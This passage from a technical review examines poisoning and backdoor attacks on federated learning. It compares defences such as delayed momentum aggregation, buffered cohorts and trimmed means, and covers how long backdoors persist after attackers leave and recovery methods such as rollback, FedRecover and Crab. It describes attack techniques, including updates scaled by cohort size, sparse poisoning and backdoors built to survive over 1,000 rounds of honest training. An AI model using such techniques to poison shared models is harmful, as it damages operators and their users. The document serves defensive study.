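With β = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a stored vector loses 9% of its length per round of absence and retains 39% after ten rounds. Attackers' vectors shrink at the same rate and stay in the aggregate after the attackers leave unless the server deletes them.

A more obvious design would leave absent clients' vectors unchanged and replace a participating client's vector with a weighted average of its old and new values, with weights 1 − β and β. Otsuka and colleagues reject this design because they calculate that it adds variance proportional to the squared length of the stored vector. That calculation appears to be mistaken. For a stored vector v and an exact gradient h, the obvious design moves v by β(h − v) with probability p, so its variance is β²p(1 − p)‖h − v‖², while DeMoA's is β²p(1 − p)‖h‖². If v is 1.0 and h is 1.2, ‖h − v‖² is 0.04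 and ‖h‖² is 1.44, so the obvious design has lower variance in that round. The convergence proof covers only DeMoA's rule, so it does not depend on this comparison.

Momentum also helps defend against an attack called A Little Is Enough, in which malicious clients send changes small enough to pass for ordinary noise, and the bias builds up over many rounds. Momentum averages each client's gradients over time, which reduces the noise and makes a steady bias easier for a robust rule to limit. Otsuka and colleagues argue that the method of Allouah and colleagues is vulnerable to this attack because it lacks momentum.

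DeMoA's guarantee assumes smoothness, bounded noise and bounded differences between honest clients. The error falls to a floor of order cqζ², where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. Lower participation slows training but does not raise this floor, unlike rarer refreshes in the clipping method. However, the proof also requires

$$q < \min\left(\frac{1}{2},\ \frac{1}{60c\,(B^2 + \beta(1-p))}\right)$$

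where B measures how far differences between clients grow with the gradient itself. Otsuka and colleagues call this mild because the limit does not shrink to zero as participation falls. But with their example values of c = 10, B = 0 and β = 1, and with p = 0.1, it allows only one malicious client in 540. A smaller β loosens the limit but makes the stored vectors slower to respond. Their experiments used q = 0.2, so support for DeMoA at such fractions is mainly empirical.

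In the experiments described in the previous section, Otsuka and colleagues ran five attacks against four robust rules, with three random seeds. Where robust FedAvg collapsed, DeMoA kept training and reached the highest final accuracy in most settings. The momentum variant of clipping usually kept training too, but with lower accuracy, and on non-IID data its results varied widely between seeds and it sometimes failed completely. DeMoA also did poorly with some of the robust rules. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to combinations of participation and malicious fraction that those rules cannot tolerate.

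In a separate test with 20 clients, p = 0.5 and no attackers, DeMoA outperformed ordinary momentum training, and clipping did worst. Clipping can therefore reduce accuracy even without an attack.

In all of these comparisons, each client computed one gradient per round, whereas clients in FedAvg normally take many local steps. Neither group tested backdoors. Otsuka and colleagues tested an attack in which malicious clients copy an honest one, but left attacks designed to exploit the stored vectors to future work.

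DeMoA adds no communication after the start, but the server must store one vector per client. ResNet-18, the network used for CIFAR-10, has about 11 million parameters, so each vector takes about 45 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The total is about 1.1 gigabytes for 25 clients and 45 terabytes for a million. The server must also recognise returning clients, which it can't do in many cross-device systems. Old vectors are useful only if the model has moved little since the client last took part, so training must take small steps when clients are absent for long periods.

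The proof also assumes that every client joins the first round. If the server starts with zeros instead and uses the median, the model cannot move until about half the clients have taken part. That takes about seven rounds at p = 0.1 and 69 at p = 0.01.

### Skipping thin rounds and buffering updates

A simpler measure is to set a minimum cohort size and skip any round that falls short. The server can also buffer the updates from those rounds and aggregate them once it has enough. Maric and Abbas tested both in their simulated estimation problem, with 200 clients, q = 0.15 and 3% participation.

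Skipping rounds with fewer than eight clients removed the error spikes that occurred with no minimum. But the average cohort was six, so the server would skip about three rounds in four, and the error took nearly 300 rounds to approach its final level. Buffering was initially about as fast as training with no minimum and also avoided the late spikes.

Maric and Abbas overstate their result when they conclude that the minimum cohort size eliminates poisoning events. A cohort of eight from this population still has at least four malicious clients about 2% of the time. For q = 0.15 and 300 rounds, the convergence formula in the previous section gives a minimum of 37 clients, which a buffer would need six or seven rounds to collect at six arrivals per round. Attackers who join together can also help a round reach the minimum, since the server counts clients without knowing which are honest.

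The updates in a buffered batch come from different versions of the model, so the batch is not equivalent to a large cohort. The server also has to count each client only once per batch, or an attacker that is always online could fill the buffer.

*SecureAFL* (2026) describes BASGD, a related method for asynchronous systems, which accept updates whenever they arrive. BASGD averages the updates within each of several buffers and then takes the median across the buffers. Averaging first can reduce the number of attackers the method tolerates. If 20 updates fill five buffers of four, three malicious updates in different buffers corrupt three of the five averages, so the attackers control the median with 15% of the updates.

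Maric and Abbas make three further proposals without testing them. The server could trim more values when the cohort is small, cap the weight of clients that take part unusually often, or use satellite schedules to prepare for rounds with few clients.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

The server has to choose b, the number of values a trimmed mean drops from each end, but it rarely knows the true number of attackers, m. As the previous section noted, setting b too low is worse than setting it too high. Suppose b is less than m, honest clients send 0, and all m attackers send the same value v. The trimmed mean is then v(m − b)/(n − 2b). With n = 16, m = 4 and b = 3, this equals v/10, and attackers can make v as large as they like. Chen and colleagues proved that training can then diverge from any starting model and at any constant step size, even on well-behaved loss functions.

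If b is too high, the rule discards information from honest clients. Chen and colleagues showed that the worst-case error left after many rounds of training is proportional to ζ² times the factor b/(n − m − b) from the previous section, so overestimating b raises this error more when clients' data differ more.

They measured the effect of both mistakes on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, all taking part in every round. The server used a trimmed mean, and malicious clients sent random noise. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

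| Attackers (m) | Tolerated (b) | Very different client data | Similar client data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 7 | 43.7 | 74.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one caused a loss of 43 to 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by three caused a loss of 2 to 11. When the number is uncertain, the server should therefore use the higher value. However, the maximum setting caused a loss of 22 points when clients' data differed greatly and there were no attackers. Random noise is a crude attack, so a subtler one might change these figures.

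When the server samples clients, it has to set b high enough for the rounds with the most attackers, which is well above the average number. DeMoA avoids this because its aggregate always includes all f malicious clients, so b can equal f if the server has a good estimate of f.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mainly on whether the server can gather a large enough cohort over several rounds and whether it can store a vector for each client.

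| Cohort size | Memory per client | Expected malicious fraction | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At or above the safe size | None | Below one half | Robust aggregation, with b set above the average number of attackers |
| Too small, but reaches the safe size over a few rounds | None beyond a temporary buffer | Below one half; simulated at 15% | Buffer updates; skip thin rounds if stale updates are a problem |
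| Always too small | One stored vector | Tested at 20%; proof covers much less in typical examples | Delayed momentum aggregation |
| Always too small | None | Tested at 25% | Clipped gradient differences, with occasional large cohorts if the guarantee matters |
| Any | Any | One half or more of available clients | None of these; the server needs trusted data or control over who joins |

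## What fades when honest training continues

All of these measures can let some poison through, so the operator may still have a damaged model after the attackers have gone. The response that takes the least work is to keep training and rely on passive recovery. Its speed depends on how far the attack moved the model and how strongly honest updates move it back. Cohort size clearly affects the first, but it is much less clear whether it affects the second.

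### A one-parameter model

A model with a single parameter illustrates the difference, though it does not describe a real network. Let e(t) be the parameter's distance from the value that honest training would settle on, t rounds after the last malicious update. Each round moves the parameter a fixed fraction, 1 − r, of the way towards the value that suits the current cohort. That value is off by some amount x(t), because a random sample of clients is never perfectly representative:

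$$e(t+1) = r\,e(t) + (1-r)\,x(t)$$

On average x(t) is zero. If the values that suit individual clients have variance s², the variance of x(t) is about s²/n, provided the population is much larger than the cohort. Applying the rule t times gives

$$e(t) = r^t e(0) + (1-r)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} r^{\,t-1-k}\,x(k)$$

The noise terms average to zero, so the average error after t rounds is r^t e(0). This expression does not contain n. From the same starting error, a cohort of five and a cohort of 500 recover at the same average rate. Cohort size matters only through the initial shock e(0) and the noise left over at the end, whose variance approaches

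$$\frac{1-r}{1+r}\cdot\frac{s^2}{n}$$

If r = 0.9 and the model counts as recovered when the error is at most 1, then, ignoring noise, an error of 10 takes 22 rounds (10 × 0.9²² = 0.98) and an error of 5 takes 16 (5 × 0.9¹⁶ = 0.93). Halving the initial error saves only six or seven rounds because each round removes the same proportion of the remaining error. A larger cohort also uses more client updates for the same recovery, since 22 rounds require 110 updates with five clients per round and 1,100 with fifty.

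### Shock and noise at two cohort sizes

Suppose a malicious client sends an update of size 50 in one round, and the server takes a plain average of the updates from the n sampled clients. The malicious update adds 10 to the error when n = 5 but only 1 when n = 50. Recovery then takes 22 rounds with the smaller cohort, while the error with the larger cohort already meets the threshold.

But a larger cohort also draws more attackers. With q = 0.1, the expected number is 0.5 in a cohort of five and 5 in a cohort of fifty, so the expected shock is 5 in both cases. The spread around that average differs considerably:

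| One attacked round, q = 0.1 | n = 5 | n = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shock from each malicious update | 10 | 1 |
| Expected shock | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the shock | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Chance of no shock at all | 59% | 0.5% |
| Average recovery time, in rounds | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Average recovery time if there was a shock | 23.5 | 15.0 |

The average recovery time is shorter for the small cohort even though the average shock is the same. Recovery time grows with the logarithm of the shock, so a few large shocks take fewer rounds to recover from than many moderate ones. But an operator who knows that an attack got through should expect a longer wait with the small cohort, where successful attacks cause larger shocks.

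The remaining noise can matter as much as the shock. With s = 10, its standard deviation is 1.03 for five clients and 0.32 for fifty. A five-client system would then be outside the threshold of 1 about a third of the time even if it had never been attacked, so an operator waiting for the error to drop below 1 and stay there could wait indefinitely.

### Where the model breaks down

The drop from 10 to 1 assumes that the attacker ignores the cohort size. If the attacker instead multiplies its update by the cohort size n, it adds 50 at either size, and recovery takes 38 rounds.

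If the attackers remain in the population, the error does not decay to zero. With q = 0.1, new shocks averaging 5 per round keep the average error near 5/(1 − r) = 50, again at every cohort size. When a long attack stops, the error is typically between 35 and 65 with five clients and between 45 and 55 with fifty. Recovery then takes 34 to 40 rounds with five clients and 37 to 39 with fifty, so in this model cohort size hardly affects recovery time after a long attack.

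The value of r also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. A tenfold reduction would raise r from 0.9 to 0.99, and an error of 10 would then take 230 rounds to fade. Operators may also raise the learning rate when they enlarge the cohort, since averaging over more clients reduces noise. If that doubled the pull, r would be 0.8 and recovery would take 11 rounds. Someone comparing the two systems could easily attribute the faster recovery to the larger cohort instead of the higher learning rate.

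The most serious limitation is that a neural network has millions of parameters and its output depends on them nonlinearly. Honest training may move the parameters strongly in some directions and not at all in others.

### Damage that honest training does not reach

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, derived a version of the decay rule for many parameters. They define the effect of an attack as the difference between the actual model and the one that the same training would have produced if the malicious clients had behaved honestly. Call this difference E_t. With equal weights, and with no further attacks, it approximately follows

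$$E_t \approx \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S_t}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(I - \eta H_{i,k}\right)\right] E_{t-1}$$

where η is the learning rate, K is the number of local steps, and I is the identity matrix. H is the Hessian, a matrix that gives the curvature of a client's loss, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move.

If every client has the same curvature h along a direction, the bracket reduces to r = (1 − ηh)^K. With η = 0.01 and K = 10 local steps, a curvature of 1 gives r = 0.90, and an error of 10 takes 23 rounds to fall below 1. A curvature of 0.01 gives r = 0.999, and the same error takes about 2,300 rounds. If the curvature is zero, r is 1 and the error never fades. Honest training corrects a change only if the change makes honest clients' predictions worse, and a change in a flat direction does not.

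The bracket is an average over the cohort. If we treat the curvature as fixed, the bracket's expected value is the same for every cohort size n, so the average fade still does not depend on n. A small cohort may often include no client whose data corrects the error, and the repair then comes in fewer, larger steps.

Sun, Li and colleagues tested the explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. When attacks were effective, the product of the Hessian and the attack's effect was almost zero, as the theory predicts. In most training steps, more than 60% of the Hessian's entries were zero, so there are many ways to damage the model that honest training would not correct.

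Sun, Li and colleagues then measured how long the damage lasted, with ten clients per round. The attackers wanted the model to misclassify one particular image. Each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, in which half the clients were malicious. Neither the median nor the trimmed mean brought the model's confidence in the wrong answer below 50% within ten rounds, even when the trimmed mean discarded 80% of the values. With ten target images instead of one, the effect usually faded in five to nine rounds. They suggest that ten images need more of the parameter space and so are harder to fit into flat directions. In the ten-image tests, non-IID data slowed the fade under every aggregation rule they tried. The honest stretches between attacks averaged only nine rounds, which is too short to show how a slow fade ends.

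Their remedy, also called FL-WBC (for "white blood cell"), has each honest client add random noise during local training to parameters whose gradients barely change from step to step, a sign of low curvature. In the single-image tests, this removed the effect within one round on shuffled data and within five on non-IID data, and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. It is an active repair that requires new software on the clients.

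Sun, Li and colleagues also argue that no aggregation rule can efficiently remove damage already in the model, since the server has no access to the clients' Hessians. That seems too strong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Dao and colleagues, the backdoor faded far sooner under the trimmed mean than under FedAvg, so the rule evidently affected the fading even though the server had no curvature information.

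### How long backdoors last

In experiments from 2018, a backdoor planted by a single enlarged update worked almost every time at first, then gradually less often. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary backdoors in a next-word prediction model often disappeared within tens of rounds. They defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which it still worked more than half the time. With ten clients per round and an attacker present for 40 rounds, the lifespans for three sets of trigger phrases were 11, 17 and 18 rounds.

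Longer attacks left longer-lasting backdoors. For the second set of phrases, lifespan was 17 rounds after a 40-round attack, 25 after 60 rounds, 78 after 80 and 108 after 100. The backdoor had already reached 100% success after 40 rounds of attack. Success rate is therefore a poor proxy for the error e in the one-parameter model, because it stops at 100% while the underlying change to the network continues to grow.

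How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the task and the model. The ordinary backdoor lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to honest clients having fewer images related to the backdoor on CIFAR-100, which makes their updates less likely to erase it. They also found that backdoors were harder to erase from GPT-2, a Transformer language model with 120 million parameters, than from a smaller recurrent network.

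By 2024, attackers were designing backdoors to persist. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, sampled 10 of 100 clients per round and measured their backdoor's success 120 rounds after the attack. It still worked on 99.5% of trigger inputs for handwritten digits, 79.5% for CIFAR-10 and 57.8% for traffic signs. These rates were 34.9, 8.8 and 56.8 percentage points higher than for an older attack, whose backdoor had almost vanished from the traffic-sign model but still worked about 70% of the time on CIFAR-10. The comparison is not quite fair because, as Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of backdoors planted by several clients together, the newer attack used 14 malicious clients and the older one used four.

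More recent backdoors have lasted longer than most experiments run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, trained on non-IID CIFAR-10 images with 10 of 200 clients per round, and removed the attackers after round 400. The server used FLAME, a defence that filters, clips and adds noise to updates. Their backdoor remained effective for over 1,000 rounds of honest training, while older ones gradually declined. *SPA* (2025) describes a backdoor planted between rounds 2,000 and 2,100 that still worked more than 90% of the time when training ended at round 3,000, so it lasted at least about 900 rounds.

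Wang, Wang and colleagues go further and suggest that a backdoor becomes "effectively irreversible" once the share of attackers exceeds a small threshold. However, the experiments behind this claim kept the attackers in the population throughout. Lian and colleagues describe success while poisoning continues as exposure rather than persistence. The 1,000-round result is much better evidence about persistence because the attackers had left.

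Most earlier tests would have missed such long lifespans. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 report no period of honest training after the attack, and the longest period given in the others is 120 rounds. Persistence also varies with details that an operator is unlikely to know. In Lian and colleagues' own experiments, changing only how the attackers divided and arranged the trigger altered the success rate after 100 honest rounds by up to 18.5 points. An operator therefore cannot choose a safe waiting time for an unknown backdoor.

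### Sparse and continuous attacks

How an attacker spreads its poisoned updates over time may also affect how long the damage lasts. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse attacks, in which the malicious client poisons its updates intermittently, with continuous ones. The model detected crimes and accidents in surveillance video, and the backdoor made it classify these events as normal in dark scenes. One of the four clients was malicious, and all four took part in every round.

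Their most striking result is that a sparse attack took 250 rounds to settle below a 25% success rate, while a continuous attack took 53. Kaur and colleagues conclude that continuous poisoning creates a strong backdoor that erodes quickly, and that gradual poisoning creates one that resists dilution. But these figures come from just one of five attack settings, under FedAvg. The averages over all five settings are much closer, and the order reverses under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that discourages clients from moving far from the shared model:

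| Aggregation | Attack | Peak success | Rounds to settle below 25% | Total rounds at or above 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | Sparse | 56.7% | 120 | 336 |
| FedAvg | Continuous | 77.1% | 82 | 301 |
| FedProx | Sparse | 54.2% | 119 | 308 |
| FedProx | Continuous | 72.6% | 136 | 316 |

Even under FedAvg, the sparse backdoor took longer to settle in only three of the five settings, and in one of those the difference was a single round.

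The last two columns are also hard to reconcile. A backdoor that falls below 25% after 120 rounds and stays there cannot spend 336 rounds above that level. Probably the settling time comes from a smoothed curve or a limited window, and the success rate kept crossing the threshold afterwards. In the setting that produced 250 and 53, the total counts were 382 and 290 rounds. By this measure, the sparse attack lasted about a third longer rather than almost five times as long. Some of these rounds may not reflect the backdoor, since a clean model also misses some events in dark scenes.

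In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11 when the attacker joined only every second round of the attack, presumably because honest updates were already erasing the backdoor in between. Sparse attacks are harder to notice, but the evidence that their backdoors last longer is weak.

The four-client experiment also cannot show the effects of client sampling. Each configuration ran five times, but all four clients took part in every round, so the number of attackers per round and the mix of honest data never changed.

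### Attacks in the middle and at the end of training

A late attack leaves fewer honest rounds before training ends, and each round may repair less because honest updates are smaller by then. In the 2018 experiments, backdoors planted early in training faded quickly, while those planted near convergence tended to last, which supports the idea that repair slows down.

*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025) varied the timing of untargeted attacks on handwritten-digit classifiers. Training lasted only ten rounds, and a quarter of the clients attacked during either the middle 30% or the last 30% of them. In one attack, these clients changed the labels of their training data. In the other, they sent enlarged updates that pushed the model towards a randomly initialised one. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

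| Attack | Type of network | No attack | Middle rounds | Last rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed labels | Convolutional | 94.5 | 93.9 | 75.6 |
| Enlarged updates | Fully connected | 94.6 | 83.9 | 70.6 |
| Enlarged updates | Convolutional | 94.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Enlarged updates | Recurrent | 92.0 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| Enlarged updates | LSTM (a recurrent network with gates) | 97.2 | 8.9 | 15.3 |

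In experiments by Mapakshi and colleagues, the convolutional network recovered almost completely from the changed labels, but the enlarged updates left three networks near the 10% accuracy of random guessing, even though the attack had stopped in mid-training. Only three or four honest rounds followed the attack, so the results cannot show whether those three networks were recovering slowly or not at all. Mapakshi and colleagues conclude that models can recover because attacks in earlier rounds have little effect, which is true of the changed labels but not of the enlarged updates.

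At the other extreme, a support vector classifier (a simple linear model) matched the clean run's final accuracy to four decimal places after either attack in the middle rounds. This would happen if each client fitted the classifier from scratch in every round. In the one-parameter model, this is the case r = 0, where one honest round removes all of the attack's effect.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) likewise reports that accuracy may not recover after a severe attack, even with several clean rounds. The experiments used 12 clients and a small network on synthetic data. One possible cause is that extreme parameter values make many of the network's units give the same output for every input. Their gradients are then zero, so honest training cannot correct them. The opposite happens in the one-parameter model, where the pull towards the correct value is strongest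 when the error is largest.

In the main comparison, plain FedAvg never recovered from a client that sent random noise. But the attacker remained in the client pool throughout, and the server sampled half the clients in each round, so this result again measures continued exposure to the attack.

### Evidence on cohort size

None of these studies isolates the effect of cohort size on recovery. Most use 10 clients per round throughout. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a comparison, having run the next-word prediction task with both 10 and 100 clients per round. For the same trigger phrases, the ordinary backdoor lasted 108 rounds with 10 clients and 56 rounds with 100.

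The attack also lasted longer in the larger cohort, 150 rounds rather than 100, and the single attacker made up only 1% of that cohort, compared with 10% of the smaller one. The longer attack is unlikely to explain the shorter lifespan, since longer attacks produced more durable backdoors at ten clients per round. The attacker's smaller share could explain it entirely, because it would make the initial change smaller, and a smaller change reaches the 50% mark sooner at the same rate of fading. Faster fading in the larger cohort would produce the same result, and so might chance, as there is only one lifespan for each setting. A backdoor designed to persist showed a smaller difference, lasting 173 rounds with ten clients and 154 with a hundred.

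Larger cohorts may restore ordinary accuracy in fewer rounds, contrary to the one-parameter model, though the evidence is indirect. McMahan and colleagues found that training from scratch took fewer rounds with a hundred clients per round than with ten. Regaining accuracy after an untargeted attack resembles learning it in the first place, so larger cohorts might speed that up too. This reasoning does not apply to backdoors, which honest clients' data may not correct at any cohort size.

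## Removing the attackers' influence by rollback, retraining or reconstruction

When damage fades too slowly or not at all, the operator has to repair the model. This means identifying the malicious clients, excluding them, choosing a starting model, rebuilding from it and checking the result. Identification takes longer when the server samples few clients per round, because it gathers evidence about each client more slowly.

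### Identifying and excluding the attackers

A server that samples n of N clients at random sees each client once every N/n rounds on average. Suppose a detector needs five updates from a client before it can classify that client, and 100 of 1,000 clients are malicious:

| | n = 10 | n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap between a client's appearances, in rounds | 100 | 10 |
| Average time to five updates from one client | 500 | 50 |
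| Time by which a given client has sent five, with 95% probability | 910 | 90 |
| Typical time until all 100 attackers have sent five | 1,200 | 120 |
| Expected total of the malicious shares by round 500 or 50 | 50 | 5 |

Under plain averaging, the larger cohort lets in a tenth as much poison before detection, entirely because detection comes sooner. This advantage disappears if attackers multiply their updates by n.

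Long gaps between a client's updates can also make each one less informative. FLDetector, a detection method from 2022, predicts a client's update from its previous one and the change in the model since then, and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. If the previous update is 100 rounds old, the prediction has to account for a large change in the model. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector incompatible with cross-device sampling and did not test it in that setting. Even when every client participated in every round, it missed all the malicious clients on FEMNIST, though it made no errors on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They attribute the failure to greater variation among honest updates on FEMNIST, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish.

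*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) tests detection under client sampling. In its experiments, 100 simulated vehicles train a model to classify road surfaces, with 20 taking part in each of 60 rounds. Malicious vehicles relabel dangerous surfaces as safe ones, for example changing "water" to "dry road". In each round, the server splits the updates into two groups based on the part of the model that outputs the two most affected classes, then discards the group it classifies as poisoned.

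Each vehicle also has a rating that starts at 0.80. It rises by 0.05 for an accepted update and falls by 0.15 times the number of consecutive flags. Three flags in a row lower the rating by 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.90, which is more than its starting value, so the server excludes the vehicle. Because a vehicle takes part once every five rounds, exclusion takes about 15 rounds. If the detector flags an attacker only every other time, exclusion takes 15 appearances, or about 75 rounds, which is longer than the training run.

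FedTrident can exclude vehicles because their pseudonymous certificates let the server link their updates within a training run. However, Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, point out that malicious clients could rejoin after a repair, so the operator may have to repeat it.

### Choosing a starting model

A newly initialized model is the safest starting point, because retraining from scratch discards everything the excluded clients contributed. This approach also needs no record of past updates.

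Rollback keeps only the training from rounds before the attack. When 10% of clients are malicious from the beginning, 65% of ten-client cohorts include an attacker, so the first poisoned round is usually the first or second. That leaves no useful clean model to restore. Rollback therefore suits attacks that start late or involve very few clients.

With one attacker among 1,000 clients, the first malicious update arrives around round 100 at n = 10 and round 10 at n = 100. If the server needs five malicious updates to detect the attacker, it has to repeat about 400 rounds at n = 10 and 40 at n = 100. Clients compute about 4,000 updates in either case.

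A server that logs which clients took part in each round can find the first round an attacker joined. It may still be unclear whether that client was malicious from the start or came under the attacker's control later. The cautious choice is to roll back to the last model from before the client's first round, though this may discard many rounds of honest training. Saving one ResNet-18 model every ten rounds for 2,000 rounds takes only about 9 gigabytes, regardless of cohort size.

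### How FedRecover reconstructs training

Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to approximate retraining with much less work for clients. The server returns to the initial model and retrains without the attackers, but it estimates most client updates itself.

To do so, it needs a complete history from the original training: the model w̄_t at each round t and the update ḡ_t^i that client i sent. Updates here are gradients. Let ŵ_t be the model in round t of the recovery. Client i's exact update for that model would be

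$$g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + H_t^i(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

where H is the client's Hessian averaged along the straight line between the two models. The old update gives a starting value, and the second term corrects it for the change in the model.

Suppose a client's gradient is 2(w − 3) for a single parameter w. The client sent a gradient of 4.0 when the original model was at w = 5.0. The recovered model is at w = 3.5, so the server estimates the gradient there as 4.0 + 2 × (3.5 − 5.0) = 1.0, which is exact because the curvature is constant. If the server used a curvature of 1.6 instead of 2, its estimate would be 4.0 + 1.6 × (3.5 − 5.0) = 1.6.

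The server cannot compute the Hessian without the client's data, so it uses L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates curvature from past changes in the parameters and gradients. In a model with one parameter, if a change of 0.5 in the parameter went with a change of 1.0 in the client's gradient, the estimated curvature is 2. For a large model, L-BFGS combines several such pairs and returns the correction term without storing the full Hessian, which would have over 100 trillion entries for ResNet-18.

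Cao and colleagues use the two most recent pairs for each client. They found that sharing one approximate Hessian among all clients could leave the recovered model with accuracy close to that of random guessing.

Each pair requires an exact update from the client, and estimation errors build up over time. The server therefore asks clients for exact updates in four situations:

- Warm-up: all remaining clients send exact updates in the first T_w rounds, which supplies the first pairs for L-BFGS.
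- Periodic correction: they do so again every T_c rounds, which refreshes the pairs.
- Abnormality fixing: if any entry of an estimated update exceeds a threshold, that client sends an exact one. The server sets the threshold from the stored history, so that at most one in a million entries of the original updates exceeds it in any round.
- Final tuning: all remaining clients send exact updates in the last T_f rounds, so that training does not end on an estimate.

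### The error bound

Cao and colleagues bound the distance between the recovered model ŵ_t and the model w_t that retraining would produce. They assume that every client's loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction. They also assume that the error of each estimated update is at most ε, that the server uses FedAvg without abnormality fixing, that the learning rate η is small enough, and that the detector has found every attacker. Then

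$$\lVert \hat w_t - w_t \rVert \le \rho^t \lVert \hat w_0 - w_0 \rVert + \frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\eta\varepsilon, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$$

The first term is zero if both runs start from the same model. The second levels off at about 2ε/μ when ημ is small, so the bound allows larger errors when the loss is flatter. Neural networks have directions with almost no curvature, along which the bound does not usefully limit the error. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for neural networks and rely on experiments instead.

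They also read the bound as a trade-off in which the error falls exponentially as clients do more work, but this holds only if the estimates are perfect. The trade-off concerns the total number of rounds. The bound doesn't include the lengths of the warm-up, correction interval and final tuning, so it can't help an operator choose them.

### Cost and results on MNIST

Without abnormality fixing, each client has to compute an exact update in this many rounds:

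$$T_w + T_f + \left\lfloor \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} \right\rfloor$$

With T = 2,000, 20 warm-up rounds, a correction every 10 rounds and 5 final rounds, clients compute updates in 20 + 5 + 197 = 222 rounds, about 89% less work than retraining. Abnormality fixing lowers the reduction to between 87% and 89% in the main MNIST tests.

In one of these tests, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor while the server used the trimmed mean, and the attack success rate reached 100%. FedRecover and retraining both lowered it to 1%, with a test error of 7%. FedRecover saved clients 88% of the work on average.

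Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the percentage test error after an untargeted attack, for MNIST and for Purchase, a set of shopping records.

| Version | MNIST | Purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full FedRecover | 7 | 13 |
| No periodic correction | 37 | 35 |
| No abnormality fixing | 26 | 14 |
| No final tuning | 9 | 18 |

Replaying the stored updates without correction left the model close to random guessing. Training only in the exact rounds, without the estimates, gave an error of 61% on MNIST. The estimates therefore mattered a lot in this experiment, but later work suggests this was partly because training was so slow.

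### Harder data and faster training

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, wrote their own version of FedRecover because they could not obtain the original code. Their version reproduced the good results on simple data. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, compared with 92% from honest clients alone. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy from 64% to 72.7%, compared with 75.2% from honest clients alone.

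On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the recovered models were 11 and 19 points less accurate than the best that honest clients could achieve. (The paper's introduction implies gaps of 7 and 20 points.) Poisoning did not cause all of this loss, since even without an attack FedRecover reached only 79% instead of 82% on FEMNIST, and 61% instead of 66% on CIFAR-10.

Differences between clients' data made the estimates worse. In three of five Fashion-MNIST settings, FedRecover produced a model slightly less accurate than the poisoned one. In the most extreme setting, it raised accuracy from 36% to 47%, while retraining reached 85%. Khan and colleagues suggest that a client's update is hard to predict from the shared model when clients differ greatly.

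The training algorithm also affected the results. The original MNIST experiment used one small batch of data per client per round and ran for 2,000 rounds. With several local steps per round, as is normal in FedAvg, training reached 98.7% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered it only to 96.7%. In their 2025 study, Khan and colleagues found that FedRecover recovered completely under FedAvg on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They attribute this to the model's already high accuracy after warm-up, which makes estimation errors smaller.

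But retraining for the same number of exact rounds did just as well on those datasets, and better on FEMNIST. FedRecover reached about 76% on FEMNIST when clients sent exact updates in about 40 of 200 rounds, while retraining for 40 rounds reached about 80%. Correcting every three rounds raised FedRecover to 81%, but that took about 85 exact rounds, and retraining for that many rounds also exceeded 81%.

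This is consistent with the 61% error that Cao and colleagues found without estimates. A couple of hundred rounds improve the model little when each client processes one batch per round at a low learning rate, so the estimates can help a lot. When 50 rounds are enough to train the model, clients gain nothing from a method that needs 222.

Cao and colleagues found that retraining with 50 batches per round needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but over 30 times as much local computation. FedRecover may therefore still suit clients with good connections but little processing power, provided the task is simple.

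### Keeping only part of the history

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes Crab, which stores fewer updates and starts from a later model. The server divides training into windows, each of which ends when the loss has fallen by 10%. Within each window, it keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most. From each of those rounds it stores the 70% of client updates closest in direction to the average, so it stores 42% of all updates.

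Once the server knows who the attackers are, it looks for the latest stored model that they had not affected too strongly. Let I_k be the combined influence of the stored clients in the k-th stored round, and I_k⁻ the same quantity without the attackers. The rollback point is

$$j^* = \max\Big\{ j : \sum_{k \le j} \lVert I_k - I_k^- \rVert \le \beta \sum_{k \le j} \lVert I_k^- \rVert \Big\}$$

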